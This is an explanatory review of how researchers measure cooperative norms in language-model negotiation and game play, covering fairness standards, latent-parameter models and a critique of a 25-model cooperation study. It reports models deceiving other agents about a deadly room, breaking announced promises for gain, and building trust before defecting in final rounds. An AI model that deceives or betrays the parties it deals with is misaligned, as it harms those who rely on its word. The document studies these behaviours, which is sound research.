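# Measuring whether language models follow cooperative norms in negotiation

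## What counts as a cooperative norm in bargaining, and how it can be measured

In a negotiation, parties whose interests partly conflict look for an agreement that each prefers to having none. Large language models now bargain over prices, divide resources and make agreements with people and with other models, usually on somebody's behalf. To test whether models negotiate cooperatively, researchers have mostly borrowed from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and from experimental economics, in which human subjects have played the same games for decades.

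A cooperative norm is a shared rule of conduct that limits self-interest for mutual benefit. The four most common in studies of language models are dividing fairly, returning cooperation, telling the truth and keeping promises. Following such a rule sometimes leaves a party worse off. This matters for measurement because an observer learns very little from compliance when nobody has a reason to break the rule.

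### Outside options, surplus and efficient deals

Suppose a workshop wants to sell a machine. A scrap dealer will pay 60 for it, and the one interested buyer could get an equivalent machine elsewhere for 100. A party's outside option is what it gets if the talks fail (the negotiation literature calls this the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). Its surplus is what a deal gives it above its outside option. At a price of 75, the seller has a surplus of 15 and the buyer a surplus of 25, so the joint surplus is 40. Any price between 60 and 100 gives the same joint surplus and only changes how the buyer and seller divide it.

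When a negotiation covers more than one issue, as most do, the parties can increase their joint surplus. If early delivery is worth 20 to the buyer and costs the seller 5, including it adds 15 to the joint surplus, bringing it to 55. Economists call a deal efficient, or Pareto-optimal, when no available alternative makes one party better off without making another worse off. A deal without early delivery is inefficient because the two could add it, raise the price by 10, and both be better off.

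An efficient deal can still be very lopsided. A deal at a price of 119 with early delivery produces the full surplus of 55 but gives the buyer only 1. An observer who saw only the price could not tell, because the split depends on both parties' outside options, which real negotiators usually hide. In an experiment, the researcher sets the outside options and can compute each party's surplus exactly, which is a large part of the appeal of artificial games.

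### Four norms and the games that isolate them

Fair division concerns how the parties split the joint surplus. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) explain what two simple games can show about a proposer's motives. In the dictator game, a proposer divides a sum of money and the receiver must accept the split. A purely selfish proposer who plays once gives nothing, so any positive offer suggests some other motive. In the ultimatum game, the receiver can refuse, in which case neither party gets anything, so even a selfish proposer has a reason to make an offer that looks fair. The gap between a model's offers in the two games is thus a rough measure of how much of its ultimatum offer comes from caution about being refused. Chan, Riché and Clifton tested GPT-3 and UnifiedQA, which are now outdated, but the reasoning behind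 the games still applies.

Reciprocity means returning cooperation and withholding it from those who don't return it. The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players cooperates or defects. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. A single round gives players nothing to reciprocate, but over many rounds a defection can lead the other player to stop cooperating. Researchers can then describe a strategy by its niceness (it doesn't defect first), its forgiveness and its readiness to retaliate. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) applies these terms to language models. A cooperation rate alone doesn't separate these traits. A player that never retaliates scores high on cooperation but meets only half the definition of reciprocity. In fixed-strategy play,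 a model faces an opponent that follows a programmed rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews one such experiment, with 100-round games against opponents that defected at set rates. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do and tolerated occasional defections, while Llama 3 exploited its opponent unless the opponent always cooperated. All three models are old.

Honesty concerns what a party leads others to believe about the facts, and much depends on how it is defined. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a game world with four rooms. Three rooms hold food, worth 2 points to an agent alone in the room and 1 point each to two agents who share it. The fourth is a "death room", where an agent loses a point. One agent learns which room that is, and the others don't know that anyone has this information. The researchers tested eight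 models in the informed role: Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna from OpenAI, Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.2. Three other language models (the LLM judges) labelled the transcripts, and a fixed rule turned the labels into a verdict for each game.

Casey and colleagues found deception in 73% of 392 games. They counted an agent as deceptive if it withheld information the others needed or proposed the death room to somebody else. They classified only one game as containing an outright false statement about a room or about the agent's own knowledge. A researcher with a narrow definition of lying could have reported almost perfect honesty from the same games, though most people would call it deceit to send a companion into a room one knows to be deadly.

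Promise-keeping concerns a party's own future conduct. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a lie whenever an agent's final action differs from the one it publicly announced. Game theorists call such announcements cheap talk because they aren't binding and don't directly affect payoffs. An agent may announce an action honestly and then change its plan, so identifying dishonest promises requires knowing what the agent intended at the time. *When Agents Lie* (2026) therefore records a private plan before the public announcement and the action after it. In the conditions with the most deception, the agent had already planned to deviate in more than 90% of the cases where it broke its announcement.

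There is some evidence that one number can't cover all four norms. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models that cooperate often in the prisoner's dilemma don't demand less when they bargain.

### Fairness has several standards

Take two parties who can choose among three deals. The numbers are surpluses, so failed talks give each party zero.

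| Deal | First party | Second party | Sum | Product | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | **12** | 20 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 11 | **30** | 5 |
| C | 5.2 | 5.2 | 10.4 | 27.04 | **5.2** |

All three deals are efficient, because switching from any one to another makes somebody worse off. Each is also the fairest deal under a different long-established standard in bargaining theory. The utilitarian standard ranks deals by the sum of the parties' surpluses, which puts A first. The Nash standard, named after the mathematician John Nash, ranks them by the product of the surpluses, which puts B first. The egalitarian standard ranks them by what the worse-off party gets, which puts C first.

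The product, the least intuitive of the three, rises whenever one party's surplus grows by a larger factor than the other's shrinks. Going from C to B multiplies the first party's surplus by 1.15 and divides the second's by 1.04, so the product rises. Going from B to A multiplies the first party's surplus by 1.67 but divides the second's by 2.5, so the product falls by a third.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché et al., 2021) adds a fourth standard, from Kalai and Smorodinsky, under which the ratio of the parties' surpluses should equal the ratio of their maximum possible surpluses. Here the maximums are 10 and 5.2, a ratio of 1.92. B comes closest, with a ratio of 1.2.

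The standards also differ in what they assume about units. Suppose the researcher doubles the second party's points, so that the deals become (10, 4), (6, 10) and (5.2, 10.4). B still has the largest product, but it now also has the largest sum and the largest minimum, so the standards no longer disagree. Sums and minima make sense only if a point to one party is comparable with a point to the other. Experimenters usually assume this because they assign the points themselves, but a finding such as "this model is egalitarian" can then depend on how they scaled the payoffs.

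A model's role also matters, because the first party may be sincere in arguing that A creates the most value, but A also earns that party 10. A test of fairness therefore has to put the same model in both roles, since a model that supports A as the second party is following a principle against its own interest.

### Why two cooperative parties can fail to agree

If one party holds the utilitarian standard and the other the egalitarian one, the first insists on A and the second on C. When neither gives way, both get nothing, although each would have been better off with the other's deal. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement, and it can occur even when neither party is selfish in any obvious sense.

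They trace the difficulty to what they call bargaining problems, games with several efficient outcomes that the parties rank differently. A prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, has one obvious cooperative outcome, and two well-meaning players will both aim for it. If a bargaining problem is symmetric, meaning that every outcome has a mirror image with the roles reversed, tossing a fair coin is the right choice by every impartial standard. In an asymmetric game, different impartial standards can lead to different outcomes, as with the three deals above. Some outcomes can still be ruled out. For example, no impartial standard ranks payoffs of (1, 11) above (15, 10). But that leaves a range of reasonable outcomes and no agreed way to choose among them.

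The experiments used small reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and reward. The researchers compared self-play, which here meant pairs that had learned together, with cross-play between agents that had learned separately. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma and a similar game with coins on a grid, cooperation mostly survived cross-play. In two asymmetric bargaining games, it fell mildly when the two agents had learned the same standard of fairness and steeply when they had learned different ones. In one of those games, an agent also punished moves that served another impartial standard, treating them as defection. Someone scoring that game for reciprocity would have recorded an unprovoked defection followed by retaliation.

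Stastny and colleagues then built agents that have a set of acceptable standards and switch when they notice that the other side is playing by a different one. These agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no standard in common. The drawback is that an agent willing to accept either of two standards ends up playing by whichever one a stubborn opponent insists on.

The evidence on whether language models disagree in this way is mixed. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) repeated a well-known experiment in which a group has to agree on a principle for distributing income before its members know which income they will get. Groups of language-model agents most often chose the same principle as human groups, which was to maximise overall income above a guaranteed floor, and they converged on it more heavily than people did. This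 suggests common ground, but changing the model or the language of the agents' persona descriptions significantly shifted their judgments.

*When Agents Lie* tested three frontier models in six games and found that some treated public announcements as binding promises, while others treated them as non-binding. The gap in payoffs appeared in the first round and remained after ten rounds.

A failed negotiation is weak evidence that a negotiator was uncooperative. Self-play, in which a language model negotiates with copies of itself, will tend to hide failures caused by differing standards, because the copies share the same standards.

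### From counting to measuring

The simplest measure is a raw rate, the share of occasions on which a model did what the norm requires. Shi and colleagues gave nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, a public announcement and then let them choose an action in private. On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios.

That figure combines cases where a player would gain by breaking its word with cases where it would not. One of the six games is a public goods game in which each player starts with 5 tokens, contributions grow by half, and everyone shares the result equally. If three players each announce that they will contribute all 5 and keep their word, each ends with 7.5. A player who contributes nothing while the others keep their word ends with 10. The difference, 2.5, is what Shi and colleagues call the deception incentive: the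 best payoff from breaking one's word minus the payoff from keeping it, assuming the others keep theirs. If the player had instead announced a contribution of zero, keeping its word would also be the most profitable choice, but a raw rate would still count it as a success for promise-keeping.

A better measure is the norm-following rate, the share of opportunities to break a norm in which a model follows it instead. Shi and colleagues also sort these opportunities by who would gain and who would lose. On average, the nine models broke their word in 72.9% of cases where they could gain by it without harming the group, and in 38.4% of cases where the gain came at the group's expense. Both kinds of violation break the promise-keeping norm taken literally, but only the second clearly goes against its purpose. The raw violation rate of 56.6% doesn't separate the two.

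Counting only the cases where a model had an opportunity to cooperate requires checking that the opportunity was real, which is easy with a payoff matrix and hard with a story. Chan and colleagues had crowdworkers and a language model write and judge everyday scenarios meant to have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, and the judges' false positive rate was as high as 0.85. In most of the scenarios wrongly judged to have that structure, "cooperating" would have had no clear meaning.

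The conditional rate still depends on the mix of situations, because it counts small and large temptations alike. For example, two models with the same disposition might each follow a norm 73% of the time under mild temptation and 27% under strong temptation. If four in five test cases are mild for the first model and strong for the second, their rates will be 64% and 36%.

Researchers can estimate norm-following as a latent parameter, a quantity they infer from a model's pattern of choices because they can't observe it directly. The idea comes from educational testing, where item response theory estimates a pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) treats safe responses as correct answers and points out that, unlike raw pass rates, the resulting estimates stay on a common scale when different models answer different questions. The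 Preference-Behavior Model includes a narrower latent parameter, inequity aversion.

### The general form

Let *p* be the probability that a model follows a norm in a given situation against a given opponent. The general model is

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = θ − τ + ω

where θ belongs to the model, τ to the situation and ω to the opponent. The left side is the log-odds. It is zero when following and breaking the norm are equally likely, and it can take any value, which makes it safe to add and subtract effects that would push a percentage above 100 or below zero. One extra unit takes a rate of 50% to 73%, but a rate of 95% only to 98%. Economists know the same mathematics as a logit choice model, in which a player picks the more attractive option more often but not always.

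Researchers want to measure θ, the strength of the model's tendency to follow the norm after accounting for the circumstances. Adding the same constant to θ and τ does not change the predicted behavior, so θ has meaning only relative to an agreed zero, such as the average situation in the test.

The situation's temptation, τ, covers everything that makes breaking the norm more attractive, including the payoff, the wording of the prompt and what the other agents know. Shi and colleagues, for example, told their models to maximise their final payout, which itself adds to the temptation. When Casey and colleagues told all the agents that one of them knew which room was the death room, without identifying that agent, GPT-5.6 Sol went from deceiving in 90% of its games to 0%, and Claude Opus 5 from 100% to 18%. Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 continued to deceive at high rates.

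The formula assumes that a change in the situation shifts every model by the same amount on the log-odds scale, which may not be true. In another variant, the informed agent read that the death room was permanently fatal. Opus 5 dropped from 100% to 76%, and no other model moved by more than ten points. If Opus 5's true starting rate was 93%, the low end of its confidence interval, an equal shift would have taken Claude Sonnet 5 from 59% to about 26%. The margins of error are wide with 49 games per model, but the data suggest that models differ in which situations lead them to break the norm, as well as in how easily they break it. A careful analysis would add a term for differences in how models respond to each situation.

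The opponent effect, ω, accounts for partners who bring out better or worse behaviour. Casey and colleagues had every model meet every other the same number of times, so no model scored higher just by meeting more of the partners who bring out good behaviour. In self-play, the model and the opponent are always the same, so only the sum of θ and ω can be estimated, not each one separately.

Using the minus sign also assumes that a higher θ always means more norm-following. That suits a question like "did it keep its promise?" but suits reciprocity less well, because a player can retaliate too little or too much. For such cases, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a curve that multiplies a rising logistic function by a falling one, so that success is likely only when θ is within a certain range. The paper doesn't test the curve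 on cooperative norms. It measures traits like risk aversion and introversion, and adding such traits to a prediction of twelve models' success on unfamiliar benchmarks gave a real but small improvement of 0.019, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### What a family average assumes

A model family is the set of models from one developer, across sizes and generations. The general form adds a second level, in which each model's θ is drawn from a bell curve with spread σ around its family's average. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends multilevel models of this sort for AI evaluations, partly because they stay stable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

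The gain comes from partial pooling, which *A Deep Learning Method for Comparing Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2023) describes as a compromise between analysing each group alone and combining all the data. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 deceived in all 49 of their standard games. Estimated from those games alone, their log-odds of honesty are minus infinity, which can't be right. The family level makes the estimates finite by pulling them towards Sonnet 5's. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* finds that methods that ignore hierarchical structure give biased estimates and can suggest differences between models that don't exist.

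This approach assumes what statisticians call exchangeability, which means that before seeing the data, the analyst has no reason to expect one member of the family to differ from another in any particular direction. That assumption is hard to defend for a small, cheap model and a large flagship, or for models released two years apart. If size or release date matters, the formula should include it.

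How well the assumption holds seems to depend on the norm. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* found that four frontier Anthropic models had cooperation rates within 2.5 percentage points of one another, so a family average summarizes them well. In Four Bridges, deception rates ranged from 59% to 100% among the Claude models and from 6% (Terra) to 90% (Sol) among the GPT-5.6 models. An average for GPT-5.6 would describe neither Terra nor Sol, and with three models per family, any estimate of the spread is also very uncertain. NIST, the US standards agency, notes in AI 800-3 that statistical models of this kind rest on more assumptions than simple averages do but offer some means of checking them.

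### One act, several explanations

Even a perfect estimate of θ describes only what a model tends to do and doesn't explain why, which is known as the identification problem. A player may cooperate because it cares about the other's payoff, because it expects retaliation if it defects, because it wrongly believes the other side is about to cooperate or is kinder than it is, or by mistake. These four explanations fit the same observed choice but predict different behaviour once the game ends, the stakes rise or the opponent changes.

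Beliefs are the hardest of these to account for. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) shows, in a theoretical model of the prisoner's dilemma, that cooperation can depend on what players believe about each other's altruism rather than on how altruistic they are. When the fear of being exploited outweighs the temptation to defect, cooperative and uncooperative outcomes can both be stable under the same payoffs and the same correct initial beliefs. Two equally altruistic groups could then cooperate at very different rates, and in the logit form, this difference would appear as a difference in tendency.

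A model can appear to follow a cooperative norm when it has only made a mistake. In the weakest-link game that Shi and colleagues used, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own. If a player has announced 5 and the lowest announcement among the others is 2, it loses 4 by keeping its word and earns 2 by dropping to 2, which hurts nobody. Models often kept their word in this game, but they rarely missed a chance to gain harmlessly by breaking it in games with only two options, where the better move is easy to see. They probably kept their word in the weakest-link game because they didn't calculate the payoffs.

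A model's statements about its motives don't establish whether it follows a cooperative norm. *From Apology to Action* (2026) had models play a dilemma in which they could apologise and pay compensation. In one trial, a Claude model proposed that both sides cooperate, paid two penalty points, and then defected. A Mistral model chose to compensate its opponent but transferred zero points every time. The results don't show whether these messages were deliberate persuasion, reflected a different reading of the payoffs, or came from a mismatch between writing a message and choosing an action.

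Experimental design can rule out some explanations for a model's behavior. In the dictator game, the receiver has no move, so neither fear of retaliation nor a belief about the receiver's choice can explain a generous offer. Researchers can also record a model's beliefs by asking it to predict its opponent's move before choosing its own, a prompting method that *Agentic Large Language Models* describes as a way to improve coordination. To estimate how often models make mistakes, researchers can look at cases in which breaking the norm helps nobody. The nine models in Shi and colleagues' study broke their word in a way that helped neither themselves nor the group in 19.3% of the cases where this was possible. Some of these may have been failed attempts at free-riding, but the rate is high for a first estimate of error. Models may also keep promises by mistake, since nothing suggests that errors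 lead only to broken ones.

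## Twenty-five models in thirty-eight games: cooperation rates by developer

For *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (April 2026), Felipe Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on the same 38 games. He concludes that a model's developer predicts how often it cooperates better than its size, generation or reasoning ability does. Cooperation rates differ enormously between models in his data, but the evidence for differences between developers is much weaker, mainly because the models didn't all face the same opponents.

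### The games and the scoring

Ten of the games test cooperation, six coordination, and five strategic depth, meaning how many steps ahead a player reasons. Competition and risk have four games each, and fairness, trust and negotiation have three each. Most games last ten rounds, and the prompt includes this number at the start.

The prompt follows the format in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues). It gives the rules and payoffs in words, then a record of all earlier rounds, then a request for the next move. Neutral letters such as J and F stand for the moves, and both the letters and their order vary at random. A model therefore can't score well just by favoring the word "cooperate" or the first option. There is no system prompt to give the model a goal or a personality.

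None of this disguises the game, so a model trained on text about the prisoner's dilemma can recognise it from the payoffs. Affonso planned versions with cover stories and stated goals but didn't run them at scale.

A model's cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which it makes the cooperative move, averaged over the cooperation games. Both players can sometimes score more with a lower rate. In the standard prisoner's dilemma used here, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets nothing. In the "harsh" variant, the lone defector gets 7. Two players who take turns defecting in that variant each average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 from steady cooperation, so the best arrangement for both has a cooperation rate of only 50%.

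Affonso had sixteen mostly smaller models play each other, copies of themselves and a set of fixed strategies, five times for each combination of game and opponent. Nine larger models, which he calls frontier models, played only the fixed strategies, once per combination. The thirteen fixed strategies for the prisoner's dilemma include tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, and grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent first defects, then defects in every later round.

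### Similar at competing, far apart on cooperating

The models score similarly on coordination and strategic depth but vary much more in how often they cooperate. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 0.06 for coordination, 0.11 for strategic depth and 0.52 for cooperation rates. Akata and colleagues found that older models coordinated poorly, so the coordination result looks like progress, although Affonso's coordination score includes matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by not matching the other.

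The table gives all 25 cooperation rates, in percent.

| Developer | Frontier models (fixed strategies only) | Other models (also met each other) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6: 71.5; Sonnet 4.6: 70.9; Opus 4.5: 70.4; Sonnet 4.5: 69.0 | Claude Haiku 4.5: 39.8; Haiku 4.5 Thinking: 39.3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 53.7; GPT-5.4: 48.4; GPT-5.3: 23.0 | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3; GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5; GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1; GPT-5 Mini: 6.3; GPT-5 Nano: 1.5 |
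| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 56.2; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 35.7 | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8; 2.5 Flash: 28.5; 2.5 Flash Thinking: 26.5; 2.0 Flash: 8.3 |
| Alibaba | | Qwen 3.5 Flash: 49.4 |
| Mistral | | Ministral 14B: 37.5 |
| DeepSeek | | DeepSeek R1: 36.6; V3: 31.0 |
| Meta | | Llama 3.3 70B: 19.9 |

Affonso cites meta-analyses in which people cooperated about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and contributed 37.7% of their money in public goods games. Fourteen of the 25 models have cooperation rates above 37%. The human and model rates aren't directly comparable, because the models played ten rounds against the same opponent, which gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate early on.

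*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared human data with results from open models in the Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Phi and Qwen families, using both constant and changing opponents. People cooperated more when the opponent stayed the same, while the models as a group cooperated somewhat less.

The human figures for sharing money are easier to use. Across many studies, people offer about 40% in the ultimatum game, and Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50%. In trust games, one player sends money to another, who receives triple the amount and decides how much to return. People send about half of their money. On Affonso's trust index, which runs from 0 to 1, GPT-5 Nano scored 0.03 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.66. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.59, slightly above the Anthropic average, even though it cooperated in only a fifth of rounds.

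### Demands in bargaining don't follow cooperation rates

In the result that bears most directly on negotiation, Affonso found no relationship between how often models cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and how much they demanded in the Nash demand game. In the Nash demand game, two players each claim a share of 100 tokens without seeing the other's claim. If the claims add up to 100 or less, both get what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. When models played each other, their average demands fell between 32% and 51% of the total. A model's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore not a useful guide for choosing a modest negotiator.

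The evidence for this is weaker than Affonso's wording suggests. He states the conclusion for a model that cooperates 70% of the time, but the four Claude models near 70% never played other models. The demands he cites come from models with cooperation rates between 1.5% and 56.8%. He also reports that Anthropic's models demand 32% to 41% in this game while OpenAI's newest models demand more. Cooperation rates and demands may therefore be related, but he gives no correlation coefficient.

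A low demand is also hard to interpret. If the other side is likely to claim 60, claiming 40 earns the most, so a timid player and a generous one can make the same claim. Two players who each claim 40 leave 20 tokens unclaimed. The battery includes a negotiation over three issues, where a pair could increase their joint surplus by trading one issue against another. But Affonso's negotiation measures only cover how much a model demands and how much its demands vary, so they don't show whether any pair found those trades.

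Still, the narrow range of demands makes sense, because an even split is the obvious way to divide 100 tokens. There is no equally obvious answer to how long to keep cooperating with a stranger.

### Opposite trends at OpenAI and Google

Affonso reports that cooperation rates fell at OpenAI from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and rose at Google from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. His OpenAI sequence mixes two sizes of model, so part of the fall could reflect smaller models. But rates also fell within each size, from 50.3% to 38.5% to 6.3% for the Mini models and from 15.1% to 1.5% for the Nano models.

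The decline doesn't extend to OpenAI's larger models. GPT-4.1 cooperated in 53.7% of rounds, GPT-5.3 in 23.0% and GPT-5.4 in 48.4%. Google's rise has an exception too. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Google model in the set, cooperated in 35.7% of rounds, against 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. Both Gemini models played under the frontier design, and their confidence intervals don't overlap. A company that replaces one of these models with its successor can't assume that the new one will behave like the old one, but the data don't support describing the two developers as following opposite "trajectories".

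### What the last round can reveal

When both players know that round ten is the last, neither can be rewarded or punished later for what they do in it, so defecting scores higher whatever the other player does. If both will defect in round ten anyway, neither has a reason to cooperate in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. People follow it only partly, and 10% to 20% of them still cooperate in the final round.

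The last round can therefore help distinguish a player that cooperates because it expects cooperation in return from one that cooperates without that incentive. The two can act the same way for nine rounds and differently in the tenth. The table gives cooperation rates in percent for six of Affonso's models. The last two columns show how often each model cooperated right after its opponent cooperated or defected.

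| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 | 62.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

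Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in over half of its ninth rounds and in none of its tenth rounds. Affonso calls this strategic exploitation, in which a player builds trust and then exploits it at the end. GPT-4.1 did almost the same, so the pattern isn't limited to Google's models. Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation rate barely changed between the last two rounds, but Sonnet 4.5's fell by almost half. Sonnet 4.5 is therefore an exception to Affonso's summary that Anthropic's frontier models sustain 57% cooperation to the end.

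Affonso suggests that for the models that stay at about 57%, cooperation may be a value in itself. But these models don't cooperate unconditionally. Opus 4.6 cooperated after 92.8% of its opponents' cooperative moves and after only 4.5% of their defections. A player that reciprocated at those rates would cooperate in 57% of tenth rounds if 59% of its opponents had cooperated in the ninth. Opus 4.6 may therefore have kept reciprocating as if the game weren't ending. Affonso doesn't report how often it cooperated in round ten when its opponent had cooperated in round nine, which would be the most informative number.

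A model might also cooperate at the end because it hasn't worked out that the final round is different, a possibility Affonso acknowledges. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found something similar in a 32-billion-parameter model. When told explicitly that it was in the final round, the model still contributed its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings tested. It contributed more when the game had no fixed end, so it responded to the general description of the game without reasoning backwards from the last round. This explanation is less likely for Opus 4.6, but a researcher could check by asking the model which final move earns the most points.

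Defection in the last round is ambiguous as well. A player that would return cooperation may defect because it expects the other side to defect. Holding back at the end also sometimes harms nobody. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), groups had to contribute 120 units to a common pool over ten rounds or risk a loss. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped contributing in round ten mostly when the pool already held 120. Qwen3-235B contributed 2 units in almost every one of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so its groups nearly always finished just short. In self-play with GPT-5.6 Luna, every group that missed the target when there was something to lose had been on or ahead of schedule until the last round. Counting final-round zeros would not distinguish Haiku's behaviour from Qwen's.

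*Coopshift* (2026) tested the effect of expecting another round more cleanly. It gave each model the same invented history at the same round number and changed only whether the prompt said that this was the final round or that there was a 99% chance of another. If models cooperated strategically, the chance of another round should have made them more cooperative. It did in a game about sharing a common resource, but it made almost no difference on average in a public goods game and made choices less cooperative in a third game. A drop in cooperation in round ten of a prisoner's dilemma may therefore not predict what the same model will do at the end of a different kind of interaction.

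Another option is to run games with no known end point. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* describes tournaments run by King's College London and the University of Oxford in which the models knew only the probability that the game would stop.

### Reciprocity, and what can pass for it

Affonso sorts the models into types by how they respond to the opponent's last move. Claude Opus 4.6, which usually cooperates after cooperation and rarely after defection, is a "strict reciprocator". The Gemini 3 models are "grudge-holders" because they almost never cooperate after a defection. GPT-5 Nano is an "unconditional defector". Unlike these models, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after defections (22.2%) than after cooperative moves (14.3%), so an opponent could do better against it by defecting.

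The distinction between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders has little support. A grudge-holder refuses to cooperate even after its opponent resumes cooperating, but Affonso's measure uses only the previous round. A perfect tit-for-tat player, which holds no grudges, would also cooperate after 0% of defections. By Affonso's 3% cutoff, GPT-4.1 should also count as a grudge-holder, but his table lists it as a strict reciprocator.

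The last round also distorts the figures. It accounts for one in nine of the moves in this calculation, and Gemini 3 Pro always defected in it. If the model's opponents cooperated about as often in round nine as in other rounds, leaving out the last round would raise its rate of returning cooperation from 77.5% to about 87%, which is fairly close to Opus 4.6's rate.

A more basic problem is that a model can seem to reciprocate when it is only repeating itself. For example, a player might ignore its opponent and usually repeat its own last move. If the opponent plays tit-for-tat, the opponent's last move copies the player's move from two rounds ago, which the player probably repeated in the last round and will probably repeat in the next. The record will therefore usually show the player cooperating after its opponent cooperates and defecting after its opponent defects.

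Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, separated the two effects by comparing moves with the player's own previous choice held constant. In all five models they tested, a model's own last move had more influence than its partner's. The margin was modest for Claude Haiku 4.5 and larger for GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3 235B. A partner's cooperation made Qwen slightly less likely to cooperate. Affonso's most cooperative models respond so sharply that they may well be true reciprocators, but his index can't establish this.

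*SODE* (2026) offers one explanation for why some models hardly ever cooperate. In their written reasoning, reasoning models often calculate the expected payoff of a single turn and leave out the rest of the game. A model that does this will defect every time, without intending to exploit anyone's trust.

### The same rule against different opponents

A player that returns cooperation will have a higher cooperation rate when its opponents cooperate more. In a ten-round game, a tit-for-tat player cooperates in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, but only in the first round against one that always defects. If three-quarters of its opponents always cooperate and the rest always defect, its cooperation rate is 77.5%. If half always cooperate and half always defect, the rate is 55%, although the player follows the same rule.

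Affonso's two designs gave the models different opponents. The frontier models played fixed strategies, most of which reward steady cooperation. The smaller models also played GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which almost never cooperate.

In the published counts, opponents had just cooperated before 72% of Claude Opus 4.6's moves but only 50% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. From the second round on, Opus cooperated in about 68% of rounds and Haiku in about 37%. As a rough estimate, Opus would have cooperated in about 49% of rounds if it had faced Haiku's mix of opponents' moves and responded to them as it did in its own games. That would shrink the gap between the two models from 31 points to 12. Affonso reads the full gap as a sign that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative.

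This correction is too large, because a model's own moves partly determine how its opponents behave. Opus always opened with cooperation, which tit-for-tat then returned. Haiku's overall rate implies that it opened with cooperation only about two-thirds of the time. Opus therefore caused some of the extra cooperation it received, and the true difference lies somewhere between 12 and 31 points. Running the frontier and smaller models against the same fixed strategies, and reporting those games separately, would settle how large the difference is.

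The sixteen smaller models may not have faced the same mix of opponents either. They should all have played about the same number of games, but the count falls from 4,532 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 1,529 for Qwen 3.5 Flash, an average drop of 200 from one model to the next. That is close to the 190 games two models produce by playing all 38 games five times, so Affonso seems to have credited each pairing to only one of the two models in it. If so, Qwen's 49.4% comes almost entirely from games against itself and fixed strategies, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's 8.3% comes from games against all sixteen models.

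### How much the developer explains

Affonso cites a supplementary table for the claim that the developer explains more of the variance than model size, reasoning or generation. The table lists each developer's average, range and a few other summaries, but it doesn't divide up the variance or include model size. Its averages also don't match the individual rates. For example, Anthropic's six rates average 60.2%, but the table gives 55.2%.

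About 40% of the variance in the 25 cooperation rates lies between developers, and 60% lies between models from the same developer. The 40% overstates how much developers differ, because small groups always differ somewhat by chance. Assigning the 25 models to developers at random would, on average, put 25% of the variance between developers.

| Models | Variance between developers | Expected from random grouping |
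|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 40% | 25% |
| Nine frontier models | 69% | 25% |
| Sixteen other models | 26% | 40% |

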